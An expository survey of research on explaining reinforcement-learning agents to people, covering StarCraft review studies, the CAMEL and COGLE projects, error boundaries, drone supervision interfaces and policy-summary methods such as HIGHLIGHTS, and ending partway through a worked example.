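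The review group also raised more false alarms, despite its higher precision. On average, its members earned credit equivalent to 2.3 flaws from 13.2 reports, while the comparison group earned 0.8 from 6.3. Roughly 11 reports per person in the review group therefore identified nothing new, against five or six in the comparison group. Some of these were harmless, since members of the review group could label their reports and used labels such as "no problem" 70 times. An engineer who had to check every report would still have about twice as many unproductive ones to read from the review group.

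The review group also spent significantly longer on both decisions. The comparison group could have taken as long, so one benefit of the procedure may be that it keeps people at the task. Khanna and colleagues introduced the extra questions, the labels and the rule about finishing each row all at once, so their experiment cannot show whether the particular questions matter or whether any instruction to work through the tree row by row would have done as well.

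Both groups predicted the agent's action before they saw it, so making predictions cannot account for the difference between them. Dodge and colleagues believe that predicting first kept people from passively accepting whatever the agent did, but they acknowledge that they never isolated its effect. Doing so would require a group that reviews decisions without predicting them.

The result depended on participants' knowledge of the game. They recognised an impossible prediction because they knew that a nexus cannot heal, or could compare the number of buildings with the number of soldiers. The aircraft operator could similarly reject a plan in which the battery charges itself in flight. But she might miss a bad prediction about something she knows less well, such as how wind behaves around a ridge, and a newcomer would miss more.

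Software can check many such rules more thoroughly than people can, and the researchers used scripts to find candidate flaws for the experiment. *Beyond Value* (2022) presents a tool that lets developers search all the agent's predictions for violations. In one lost game of 29 decisions, the learned model made 103,520 predictions. A query for soldiers in situations with no buildings found 663 cases, 611 of them at the last decision before the defeat. But someone has to think of a rule before the tool can apply it, and a person who reviews a few decisions closely may notice an error that nobody thought to look for.

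The operator needs to know more than where the flaws are, because a false prediction on a branch the agent rejected may not have affected what it did. The project started from the question of when a user would want the agent to act on her behalf. To answer it, she has to judge which flaws lead to bad decisions and in which situations they recur. Khanna and colleagues measured how well people found flaws, but did not test whether those who found more of them better judged when to rely on the agent.

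### Explanation as teaching

Dodge and colleagues conclude from these studies that explaining an AI system is a form of teaching. Software that merely delivers an explanation is like a teacher who hands out a textbook and leaves. Burnett likewise says in Oregon State University's account of the project that explainable AI is "not something you produce or consume". On this view, designers should first decide what users need to be able to do, then choose a test of that ability. The test should have users predict the agent's actions if they need to anticipate it, or describe how it works if they need to interpret its behaviour. Designers should also expect the explanation needed to vary with the person and the decision.

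The studies left out the corrections that teachers give their pupils. Khanna and colleagues did not answer participants who asked whether a problem was real, because someone who assesses an agent at work has nobody to ask. This made the test realistic, but participants may have learned less than they could have. A training course for operators could begin with flaws that the instructor knows and give feedback on each report, before moving on to an agent whose flaws are unknown.

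Khanna and colleagues scored people only on the decisions they were studying at the time. They did not test them on another game or in a later session, so the study does not show whether people learned anything lasting about the agent. The earlier paper study offers even weaker evidence of learning. Dodge and colleagues graded the 11 participants' statements using Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of learning that teachers use, and everyone reached the fifth level, evaluation, at least once. But a participant could reach it by taking a position on a decision and giving a reason, even an incorrect one.

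Other researchers have since taken up parts of this work. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, also at Oregon State, add interactive data displays to the procedure so that people can use it on agents in more complex environments. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) judges explanations by whether they help somebody repair the agent, which is a more demanding test than finding a flaw. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) applies the Army's method to people who work alongside an agent. Its After-Action Explanation tool lets a person review a task she has just done with the agent, so that she can coordinate with it better on the next one.

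## Learning when to hand control to an AI teammate

Researchers on the CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) project studied how people decide when to rely on an agent, a question the Oregon State experiments had left open. Users played StarCraft II and could hand part of a battle to an agent or fight it themselves. According to *CAMEL*, a project page from Charles River Analytics, the company led the work with two universities and a human-factors firm, under a four-year DARPA contract worth close to $8 million. The company's researchers had started with a much simpler game, but they found very little behind the agent's behaviour that they could explain.

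### An agent that played worse against fewer enemies

In the Atari game Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid, earns points for covering them and tries to avoid patrolling enemies. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) describes an agent that played the game with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action from the screen. The agent looked skilled, appearing to hide until enemies had passed or to dodge onto a nearby part of the grid.

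Then the researchers removed one enemy. This should have made the game easier, but the agent scored significantly worse on average, and even worse as they removed more. They concluded that the agent was using the enemies as a signal for how to act and had not learned a robust strategy. Such a signal works only while the enemies appear as they did in training. A person who believed the agent was hiding would have predicted a higher score with fewer enemies.

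*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), the CAMEL team's account of the whole project, compares how agents trained with three algorithms performed on variants of the game they had not seen. The algorithms were DQN, the method behind the deep Q-network; PPO, which adjusts the policy directly; and MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it. The team concluded that many agents that seem to perform well are extremely brittle and hard to explain.

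An interface cannot teach users a pattern that the agent's behaviour lacks. The Amidar agent's weights and the pixels on the screen caused all its moves, but no statement about enemies and lines held from one board to the next. An explanation such as "it waited because an enemy was near" would have fitted the replay but misled the user about the next game. The Four Towers agent was also flawed, but it consistently avoided harming friends too strongly, so some people could learn this from the reward bars. Before designing explanations, engineers should make small changes to the environment and check that the behaviour they want to explain persists.

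### Showing where the skill runs out

If the behaviour does not survive, users can still benefit from knowing where the agent stops working. Druce and colleagues designed their Amidar interface to show this, using two measures. The first is the error in the agent's own estimates, added up from the current moment *N* to the end of the game:

VEE = Σ |*Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*) − *V*(*s*ₜ)|

Here *Q* is the reward the network predicted and *V* is the discounted reward the agent then collected. The second measure is the distance between the current situation and the most similar one in the training data. The researchers measured it in the network's next-to-last layer, because comparing raw images would give the same distance between any two player positions.

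A graph traced both measures through the game, with short written interpretations. A small error far from the training data suggests skill that carries over, but in a familiar situation it may mean only that the agent has seen that situation many times. Another panel showed what happened when the researchers added a line to the board, filled one in or moved the player. A green border meant that the agent would still have earned over 75 per cent of its usual average reward, and a red border meant that it would have earned less. The software could not show the error measure live because it had to play each game to its end to compute it.

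Eighteen people tested the interface, some with the explanations and some with only the video of the game. They watched three agents in 12 clips, filled in questionnaires, and then predicted from 36 still frames how well each agent would do. Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with explanations and 2.6 without, and average acceptance was 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without. According to the abstract, both increases were significant, but in the paper's results the difference in trust was not (p = 0.058). Even that p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12.

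The difference in acceptance is significant, but it is weak evidence that people understood the agent better, because the acceptance questionnaire asked whether the interface helped them understand how the agent would perform in different conditions, and the comparison group's interface showed no other conditions. Predictions were only slightly better with explanations. For an agent this brittle, a rise in trust without better predictions may be harmful. The team later tried CAMEL with 22 participants on software that detects pedestrians in images. Trust and acceptance rose again, but people's predictions were no more accurate.

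### Counterfactuals from a causal model

XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* describes a method for telling users what would have changed an agent's decision in StarCraft II. Software first turns the raw game data into variables a person can understand, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. It then uses several hundred recorded episodes to learn a causal model of how these variables influence one another and the agent's action. To explain a decision, the software searches the model for a variable whose value, if changed, would have led to a different action. It reports the result in a sentence, for instance that the agent would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

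Using a causal model differs from the direct way to answer a what-if question, which is to change the situation and run the policy again. Many different screens have more than two enemies in the top half, so testing one of them would not answer the question. The causal model summarises them, but it is separate from the policy and may be wrong about it.

The causal model was over 99 per cent accurate on held-out data. It can therefore predict the agent's actions in episodes like the recorded ones, but this accuracy doesn't show that it identifies what would change those actions. Like the operator who credits the battery instead of the headwind, the model can be right for the wrong reason. If every large attack in the recordings came from the top of the screen, the model might link a retreat to the enemies' position when the agent was responding to their number. To find the mistake, engineers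 would have to place a large force at the bottom of the screen in the simulator and watch what the agent did.

### The gardener and the Queen

A counterfactual can be true without explaining anything. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* uses a familiar example from the philosophy of causation, in which some flowers die because nobody watered them. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen had. Only the first counterfactual strikes people as an explanation, because watering the flowers was the gardener's job. A causal model that contains no information about jobs gives no reason to prefer either.

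This is a serious problem for software because there are so many candidates. If a model has 20 variables with five possible values each, there are 80 ways to change one variable and 3,040 ways to change two. Many of these changes might have altered the decision, but the interface has room to show only one or two of them.

A player may get little use from an explanation that follows the obvious rule of picking the smallest change that would have altered the agent's decision. In an example on the project page, a user asks why the agent attacked, and the interface shows that it would have retreated if "enemy-294" had had 50 per cent more health. A player who cannot tell that soldier from the others learns almost nothing she can apply in the next game. A vaguer statement about the strength of the enemy force would help her more, provided it is true.

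The software could choose which counterfactual to show by favoring unusual causes, which Miller found people prefer, or by using the user's question. If a user asks why the agent did not retreat, the software can discard every change that would not have led to a retreat. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) built its explanations around such why and why-not questions. It also used causal models to explain StarCraft II agents, and tested the explanations with 120 participants. But someone deciding whether to delegate needs to know what would have made the agent lose, and an explanation of what would have made it act differently does not tell her that.

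### Marines defending a base

*Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) describes a system intended to help users find the best contexts for an agent and delegate tasks accordingly. The finished system used a custom StarCraft II map on which marines defend a central base. The player could command one group of marines herself or delegate it to the agent.

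Players saw explanations after each episode, as in the step-by-step review. The interface had a replay of the battle with a timeline of the agent's actions, a plot of its confidence, and a list of the factors that drove each decision. A player could go to a moment when the agent's confidence dropped, see what it did, and read which variables had mattered. Showing explanations afterwards also meant that players didn't have to read them during a fight. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, 2021) reports that explanations improved novices' awareness of the situation but added to their mental load, and that experts performed worse with explanations because the effort of attending to them outweighed the benefit.

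The CAMEL team measured participants at baseline, and then before and after they received explanations. Charles River Analytics reports that the results supported all the major hypotheses. Participants found the explanations usable and understandable, formed more accurate mental models and achieved higher scores. They also relied on the agent appropriately, following its recommendations where it performed well but not where it performed badly.

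It is uncertain how much of this the explanations caused. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* does not report the number of participants or describe a separate control group. People get better at a game by playing it, and measuring a baseline does not remove that effect. If a player scored 50 at baseline, 60 before the explanations and 70 after them, the last ten points could come from the explanations or from more practice. Practice could also explain why players relied on the agent more appropriately, since every battle fought alongside it gives them another chance to see it fail. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed a second group that played as many battles and spent as long watching replays, but without explanations.

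The Amidar study did have such a comparison, though a small one, and the explanations barely improved prediction. The two results may still be compatible, because the StarCraft agent may have behaved consistently enough for people to learn something about it.

### First impressions that last

The team also concluded that people invent wildly wrong mental models of AI systems and that these are often hard to break. The Amidar agent suggests why. Someone who thinks it is hiding will take each pause near an enemy as further proof, and nothing in a replay of the ordinary game will contradict her. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) found that participants did adjust their mental models in response to explanations, but with a confirmation bias, so misconceptions could persist and even accumulate.

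The order in which people see a system's successes and failures can also matter. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, gave students a tool that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and ingredients. The students used it to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Some students saw the tool's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which included the video segments behind each answer and the tool's confidence in what it had detected.

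Among the 110 students in the analysis, those who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Each effect accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation, and explanations did not remove either one.

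Students then predicted whether the tool would match a search to each of 12 video frames. They were right 60 per cent of the time whether or not they had seen explanations, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Those who had seen explanations were more confident. The test was too short to identify which students understood the tool. If every student had the same 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 points by chance, and the observed standard deviations were 13 and 15.

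Later evidence suggests that early impressions do not always last. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* found only small order effects within a session. In its second experiment, 354 people corrected an image model that was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, heard that it had been updated, and then worked with a version that was right 60 per cent of the time. Their agreement with the second version did not depend on how good the first had been. The paper suggests that people may reset their expectations when they know a model has changed. Participants could also see for themselves whether the model had found the face in a picture, so they relied less on any impression of its skill.

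### The error boundary

Users can form correct beliefs about some systems more easily than about others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong the error boundary. They studied whether the boundary is parsimonious, meaning that a short rule describes it, such as "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure", and whether it is stochastic, meaning that the rule holds only some of the time.

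In the experiments, paid online workers judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation for each object. The worker could either accept it or override it with a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and overriding earned nothing. The defects followed no pattern a worker could learn, so the only way to score well was to learn when Marvin was wrong.

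Marvin erred on small circles, and one worker learned this in stages. She first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override it on those too. After one more mistake on a red circle, she apparently combined the two rules and made no further errors. Workers generally did better in later rounds. They scored lower when the boundary needed two rules than when it needed one, and their scores generally fell as the objects had more visible features. Each condition had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. This may also have removed honest workers who never found the rule, so the learning curves probably overstate somewhat how well workers learned.

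Noise made learning harder, especially when it affected both sides of the boundary. When Marvin was wrong on 70 or 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on others, more workers chose correctly as time went on. When it was wrong on 85 per cent of those objects and 15 per cent of the rest, the share who chose correctly stayed near half. The payments may partly explain this. When Marvin made errors on both sides, accepting its recommendation on an object outside the rule earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it made no errors there. Even a worker who understood the boundary perfectly might have rejected the recommendation because 1 cent was not worth the risk of losing 16.

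Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider the shape of the error boundary as well as accuracy when they choose a model. They also advise against updates that introduce errors where users have learned to trust the system, because their earlier work found that even a more accurate update could make the human and the AI perform worse together. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so the evidence for these recommendations is limited.

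### A delegation decision in numbers

The same payments can represent the choice facing the operator of the uncrewed aircraft. Suppose a successful delegated mission is worth 4 points, a failed one costs 16, and a mission she flies herself is worth nothing either way. If *p* is the chance that the aircraft succeeds, she should delegate when

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0

which means when *p* is above 0.8. Now suppose that the aircraft succeeds on 80 of 100 missions, and that tonight's has a strong wind and a stationary target. The overall record puts her exactly at the break-even point and gives her no reason to choose either way. But if she knows that the aircraft fails only when a strong wind and a moving target occur together, she can delegate tonight's mission and expect 4 points.

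Her rule matters even more over all 100 missions. In this invented example, 40 of them have strong wind, and 20 of those also have a moving target.

| Missions she keeps for herself | Delegated | Failures | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Strong wind and moving target, but only at night (10 missions) | 90 | 10 | 160 |
| Every mission with a strong wind | 60 | 0 | 240 |
| Every mission with a strong wind and a moving target | 80 | 0 | 320 |

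If the 20 failures had occurred at random, the aircraft would have been just as accurate, but no rule could have raised her expected score above zero. She could have learned only the overall failure rate from a written description of the failures.

The second and third rows both show misunderstandings. The narrow rule misses half the failures, while the broad rule wastes 20 missions that the aircraft would have completed. The broad rule scores higher with these point values. If a failure lost only 4 points, the narrow rule would score 280 and the broad rule would still score 240. Which misunderstanding a designer should correct first therefore depends on how many points a failure loses.

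## Choosing and supervising drones and other remote vehicles

In the delegation example, the operator was assumed to know already when her aircraft fails. COGLE (Common Ground Learning and Explanation) was an attempt to teach people this kind of rule for autonomous drones. PARC, a research company in Palo Alto, proposed it in 2017 for DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The company's announcement, carried by Intelligence Community News as *PARC to develop Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) science for DARPA*, described an interactive "sense-making" system meant to establish common ground between the concepts people use and the abilities a machine has learned, so that users could predict what an autonomous aircraft would do.

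### Which of two drones should fly

*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes the finished system, in which drones deliver supplies to field units in simulated mountains. For each mission, the user decides which of two AI-controlled drones would do better. Both drones have weaknesses, and the risks depend on the terrain, the mission's goals and the choices a drone makes in flight. A user who always picks the same drone will therefore sometimes be wrong.

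COGLE explains the difference between the drones in three ways. The mission in the table is invented.

| Explanation | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What each drone does | Written comparison of the two flights | Drone A flies round the ridge and drops the package from just above the clearing. Drone B crosses the ridge and drops it from higher up. |
| Why one drone can do it | Written statement of the drones' competencies | Drone A can descend between trees. Drone B stays high when there are trees near the target. |
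| Where the risks are | Marks on a map | The map highlights a tall tree beside Drone A's approach. |

The map shows obstacles that the user may have overlooked. The statements about competencies depend on counterfactual experiments. For example, developers could fly Drone B to a clearing surrounded by trees in a simulator, then remove the trees and repeat the mission. If the drone descends only the second time, the trees stopped it from descending the first time. This test changes the suspected cause directly, whereas CAMEL's causal model relied on recorded episodes. But the result may not hold everywhere, since a drone that can descend among a few trees on flat ground may fail among the same trees on a slope.

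### Explanations after the decision

One branch of the project tested whether the explanations helped people predict how well the drones would perform. Participants received explanations after they had made their decisions, and had to work out from a series of cases which drone suited which kind of mission, a process Stefik and colleagues call model induction. The explanations had only a small effect on participants' ability to pick the better drone by themselves. In complex missions, participants still did not judge the many factors that decide success as well as the AI pilots did.

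Stefik and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that success depends on a combination of many factors. If ten features of a mission can each be present or absent, there are 1,024 kinds of mission, and a person who studies 50 of them has seen fewer than 5 per cent. She may correctly learn that Drone B avoids trees, but if the next mission has trees, a strong wind and a long route, she has to judge whether Drone B's greater range matters more than its trouble with trees. Even two rules were harder than one for Bansal and colleagues' workers, and choosing between drones can require many more.

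This account is plausible, but the effect might also have been small because the explanations were unclear or participants needed more practice. Researchers could test this by giving the same explanations for simpler missions in which a single factor decides the outcome. If people then learned quickly, the number of factors was probably the obstacle; otherwise, the explanations themselves would need work.

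### Explanations before the decision

Stefik and colleagues suggest that explanations would be more useful before the user decides. This view comes from their reflections after the project, not from an experiment that compared explanations given at different times.

There is a good argument for explaining before the user decides. The explanation is then about the mission she is considering, whereas one given after a decision, as in Four Towers, can help only with later ones. She can look at the highlighted tree, decide whether the drone's path clears it, and choose accordingly, even if she could not describe either drone's abilities in general.

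But this changes the explanation's purpose. A user who chooses well when she has the explanation may have learned nothing about the drones, in which case she will be no better prepared for a mission where the explanation is missing or wrong. She may also accept a recommendation just because it comes with reasons. Under Kaur and colleagues' remedy, which would apply here, the user makes a provisional choice before she sees the explanation and a final one afterwards.

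To test pre-decision explanations, an experimenter would have to include missions on which the system recommends the wrong drone. Suppose it recommends the right one on 80 missions out of 100. A user who always accepts will get 80 right, with or without explanations. If the explanations lead her to reject 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations and four of the 80 right ones, she will get 88 right, so the explanations will have improved her decisions. To find out whether she had learned anything from them, the experimenter would have to give her more missions without explanations.

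Explanations are also of limited help when both drones' plans are flawed, because neither drone may be good enough for the mission. The COGLE team built a proof of concept that automatically combined knowledge from several imperfect AIs and found better solutions than any of them had alone. For some missions, improving the plan may help the field unit more than explaining how two poor ones differ.

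### A chat assistant for vehicles out of sight

Once a drone is in the air, its supervisor has less time to study explanations and often cannot see the vehicle. Many control screens show it only as a moving dot. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) describes MIRIAM, an assistant that operators can type or talk to. It communicates with drones, ground robots and underwater vehicles, sends updates and alerts, and answers questions. It can also explain that a robot is unsuitable for an inspection because its battery is low or it has no camera, and recommend another.

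In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues had an expert describe the system's behaviour aloud. They turned this account into a human-readable model and used it to generate explanations at several levels of detail. The method requires an expert who knows why the vehicle acts as it does, and there may be no such expert for a learned policy.

In the 2018 evaluation, MIRIAM's explanations marginally improved operators' mental models of what the vehicles were doing and how they worked. The change in operators' understanding over the session also differed significantly depending on what MIRIAM told them and how. The researchers measured understanding by asking operators to rate statements about what was happening and why, before and after MIRIAM explained it. These self-ratings are weaker evidence of understanding than a prediction test would have been.

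A conversational interface suits an operator who knows what she wants to ask and has time to ask it. She can get the reason for one manoeuvre without reading about the rest. In an emergency, however, she may not notice that she needs to ask, so designers have to decide which explanations the software should show unprompted. There can soon be too many of these when several vehicles are in the air.

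### Watching several drones at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied explanations of drones' decisions in software for search missions. In their scenarios, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower to keep its camera useful, and one that detects a person starts to follow them. The interface shows a map, video from each drone, and explanations of these changes. When 26 students reviewed recordings of an early version, 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

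The researchers then shortened the explanations. A label beside the drone on the map named the event and the drone's response, such as mist and flying lower. A larger box with details and video frames appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was low. The researchers tested the new design with 78 online workers who had no drone experience and seven people who did. Each online worker watched one of five recorded missions lasting about 90 seconds, and the experienced participants watched all five. The researchers stopped each recording after an explanation appeared and asked the viewer what was happening.

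Two of the recordings allow a comparison between short and detailed explanations. In both, one drone found a person and another reported mist that was not there. Of the workers who saw short explanations, 64 per cent were aware of both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detail reduced people's awareness of the situation. The difference is in the expected direction, and workers complained that things happened too fast. But the gap would not be statistically significant even if all 78 workers had been divided between these two recordings (p would be about 0.16 at best).

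There was a more serious problem in the recordings of single events. In one, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most workers (87.5 per cent) knew what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23 per cent of the questions about the state of the mission correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for a recording in which a drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experts also believed the object was a person. These viewers would have seemed well informed if they had been tested only on what the drone had done.

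Agrawal and Cleland-Huang take this as evidence that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports even when there is evidence against it. Their design cannot show that, because every recording included some explanation. The drone's reports were also easier to check in some missions than in others. Ten of the 15 complaints about recognising objects in the video came from the recording with the false person, so some viewers may have believed the drone because they could not see for themselves. To isolate the effect of explanations, another group would have to watch the same recording without them.

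Giving details only when the drone's confidence is low also has a weakness. In the mission with short explanations, the drone wrongly detected mist with high confidence, so the interface left out the box that would have shown the video frames behind its decision. A supervisor most needs that evidence when a drone is confident and wrong, but the interface cannot identify those cases from the drone's confidence. The likely harm from an error is a better guide to when to give details. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to actions that could jeopardise the mission, along with those the drone is unsure about.

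Supervisors also need time to use the evidence. When one drone reported an event, more than 80 per cent of the workers looked at its video or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at the same time, only about 20 per cent said they had looked at both videos. Moving the relevant frames next to the explanation saved some viewers from searching the screen, but an interface that selects the frames may leave out the one that would have exposed the mistake.

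Some events don't need this kind of explanation. In another mission, a drone with a mechanical failure sent a request for manual control, which the interface showed as a blinking icon of a handheld controller. Six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. They needed to know which drone had failed and what to do, but they didn't need to know the cause until the drone had landed safely.

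### Six levels of detail about a route

More detail may still be useful to someone who has time to learn. Zou (2025) tested this in a Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, using software that plans routes around obstacles. Forty staff and students who were not experts in such software each studied one of two planning methods, 20 per method.

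Theta* divides the map into a grid and explores the most promising point next. Methods of this type usually score a point *n* as

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g* is the length of the route to that point and *h* an estimate of the distance that remains. Informed RRT* instead picks points at random and connects them into a tree of possible routes. Once it has found a route, it picks new points only from an ellipse around the start and the destination, because a detour outside the ellipse could not produce a shorter one.

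Zou defined six levels of transparency, each including the information from the levels below it. Participants started at level 1 and answered the same eight questions about the method at every level. They could add and remove obstacles to see how the route changed.

| Level | What the display adds | Correct answers, Theta* | Correct answers, Informed RRT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The final route | Not tested | Not tested |
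| 1 | The area the method may search | 32% | 47% |
| 2 | The grid or the random points | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | The points it explored | 44% | 57% |
| 4 | The tree of routes it found | 49% | 61% |
| 5 | An animation of the search | 54% | 63% |

At Level 3, users can also ask why the software did not choose a different route, by clicking on a point it explored to see how much longer the route through that point would have been.

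The improvement from level 1 to level 5 was significant for both methods. Two of the questions were true-or-false and six had four options, so a person who guessed every answer would average 31 per cent, about what the Theta* group scored at level 1. However, by level 5 participants had also spent longer with the method and had already answered the questions four times. Zou kept the order fixed because the higher levels contain everything in the lower ones. A group that stayed at level 1 for all five rounds would have shown how much people learned from practice alone.

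Extra detail made some answers worse. At level 3, six of the 20 people studying Theta* correctly answered a question about the points it considers, but only one did at level 4. Zou thinks the display misled them by colouring whole grid squares, when the method uses only the centre of each. For Informed RRT*, correct answers to a question about the search tree fell from 12 at level 1 to seven at level 3, then rose to 15 when the display showed the tree itself. Intermediate detail can evidently confuse people until they see the next level.

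Even an accurate display could confuse people if the method didn't work as they expected. Routes from Theta* can cross the grid at any angle, and people who had expected them to follow the grid lines became more confused when they saw them. To some people, the search in the animation seemed to jump about at random. The formula explains the jumps. Suppose the software has explored a point that is 6 km along one route with an estimated 5 km to go, which gives a score of 11. If a point on the other side of the map has a lower score, 3 + 7 = 10, the search moves there next. The animation didn't show these scores, so viewers had to guess why the search jumped. Zou suggests adding a written or spoken explanation of the rule.

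Participants grew more confident as the levels rose, whether their answers were right or wrong. By level 5, the Theta* group rated its confidence at 75 out of 100 on average but answered only 54 per cent of the questions correctly. Zou had expected the random method, Informed RRT*, to be harder to understand, but people scored significantly higher on it (p = 0.004). Scattered points may make a random search easy to recognise, but the method's lead was largest at level 1, before people had seen any of the points. The correct answers also differed between the methods, so the questions may have been easier for Informed RRT*.

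### What supervisors looked at in live traffic

Zou then asked 16 drone experts and air traffic researchers to supervise simulated deliveries near Rotterdam The Hague Airport. They had to keep the drones at least 1 km from crewed aircraft without delaying the deliveries more than necessary. Each person completed eight five-minute runs and could turn eight kinds of information on or off. Software planned the routes, using a grid method in half the runs and Informed RRT* in the other half. The software also failed to find a new route for one drone in half the runs, and the supervisor had to deal with it.

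Supervisors made the most use of a mark showing where a drone on its current route would come closest to a crewed aircraft. The mark turned red if the two would pass within 1 km of each other. This point is hard to estimate by eye because crewed aircraft fly much faster than drones. The supervisor can see from the mark whether she has to act, but not how the software plans.

When the software failed, people wanted more information, so they turned on displays of how far the drone could still fly on its remaining battery and of the space the planner had explored. Some used the second display to look for a route. If most branches of the search tree stopped to the left of an obstacle but some got past it on the right, they would try the right. Ten of the 16 participants preferred Informed RRT*, whose display gave clearer hints of this kind. Workload was significantly lower with Informed RRT*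 only in the hardest scenario (p = 0.044), and because four scenarios were compared, that difference could be due to chance.

People opened the step-by-step replay of the search in only eight of the 128 runs. Several people were confused by a failure until they noticed that a new aircraft had appeared and blocked the drone's way. The interface had announced the aircraft in a corner of the screen, but they were watching the map. Zou concludes that highlighting changes on the map may be more useful than showing how the planner searched. This agrees with Miller's finding that people want to hear about the unusual cause.

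In the simpler failure scenario, 15 of the 16 supervisors solved the problem with each planner. In the harder one, 11 solved it with the grid method and 12 with Informed RRT*. Every supervisor had the explanations available before deciding, as Stefik and colleagues recommend, so the experiment does not show how much the explanations helped. Some supervisors took control of the stranded drone, gave it back to the planner and took control again because they could not tell whether the planner could now find a route. Zou proposes that the software keep checking for a route and notify the supervisor when it finds one.

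### What a chooser, a supervisor and a reviewer need

The operator of the uncrewed aircraft may be in all of these positions within a day. Suppose she sends it on a search in the evening, it turns back in a strong wind, and she reviews the flight the next morning.

| When | Her question | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | Should I give it this mission? | How the aircraft has done in similar wind with similar targets, and where tonight's route is risky |
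| During the flight | Do I need to take over? | That it has turned back, that the wind is the reason, and whether it can reach base |
| The next morning | Was turning back a good decision, and would it do the same again? | The forecast it used, the routes it considered, and what it would have done in less wind |

An operator may need different explanations during a flight and when she reviews it the next day. In flight, reading a full comparison of routes could take up the seconds in which she should have taken over. But a warning of only "strong wind, returning" would leave her little to learn from in the review. A wrong guess is also safer during the review, so the interface can ask for her prediction then before showing the reasons for the aircraft's actions. In flight, it should give her the facts immediately, without asking her to guess first.

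Zou likewise suggests that replays of the search are better suited to training and later analysis than to live supervision. But reviewers can examine only what the software has saved, and in Zou's tests, extracting every search tree from a running planner could slow it down considerably. Zou therefore recommends that large, real-time systems record only the data needed to reconstruct the trees afterwards. Engineers would have to choose those data before the operator's aircraft took off, without knowing which decision she would want to question.

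## Summaries of an agent's behaviour in chosen clips and written descriptions

Even if the software saves every flight, the operator cannot watch them all. A hundred missions of 40 minutes each would take her more than eight working days, and most of the footage would show the aircraft flying straight over empty ground. A person or a program has to choose the few minutes she sees, and that choice will affect what she believes about the aircraft. Researchers call this selection a policy summary. It is a global explanation, whereas the maps and bars in Four Towers explained one decision at a time.

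### Choosing clips by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the task with that of sports scouts, who cut a player's games down to a short video. Their algorithm looks for moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference to the outcome. It defines the importance of a state *s* as

I(*s*) = max_a *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min_a *Q*(*s*, *a*)

which is the gap between the agent's value estimates for its best and worst actions. If every action leads to about the same total reward, the gap is close to zero and the moment is not worth showing.

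The software runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps a list of the five most important states so far. A new state joins the list if there is room or if it is more important than the least important state on the list, which it then replaces. A viewer would learn little from a single frame, so each clip also includes the 29 states before the important one and the ten after it. To keep clips from overlapping, the algorithm waits about 50 states after each addition before it considers another. The list can therefore miss an important state that comes soon after a less important one, at least in that game.

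The five clips may also be nearly identical, because the most important moments in a game tend to resemble one another. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list, and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

Suppose, with invented values, that the aircraft meets four states in this order and the list has room for two.

| State | Carry on | Turn back | Climb | Importance |
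|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full battery, calm air, open ground | 80 | 74 | 77 | 6 |
| B: low battery, strong headwind | 10 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
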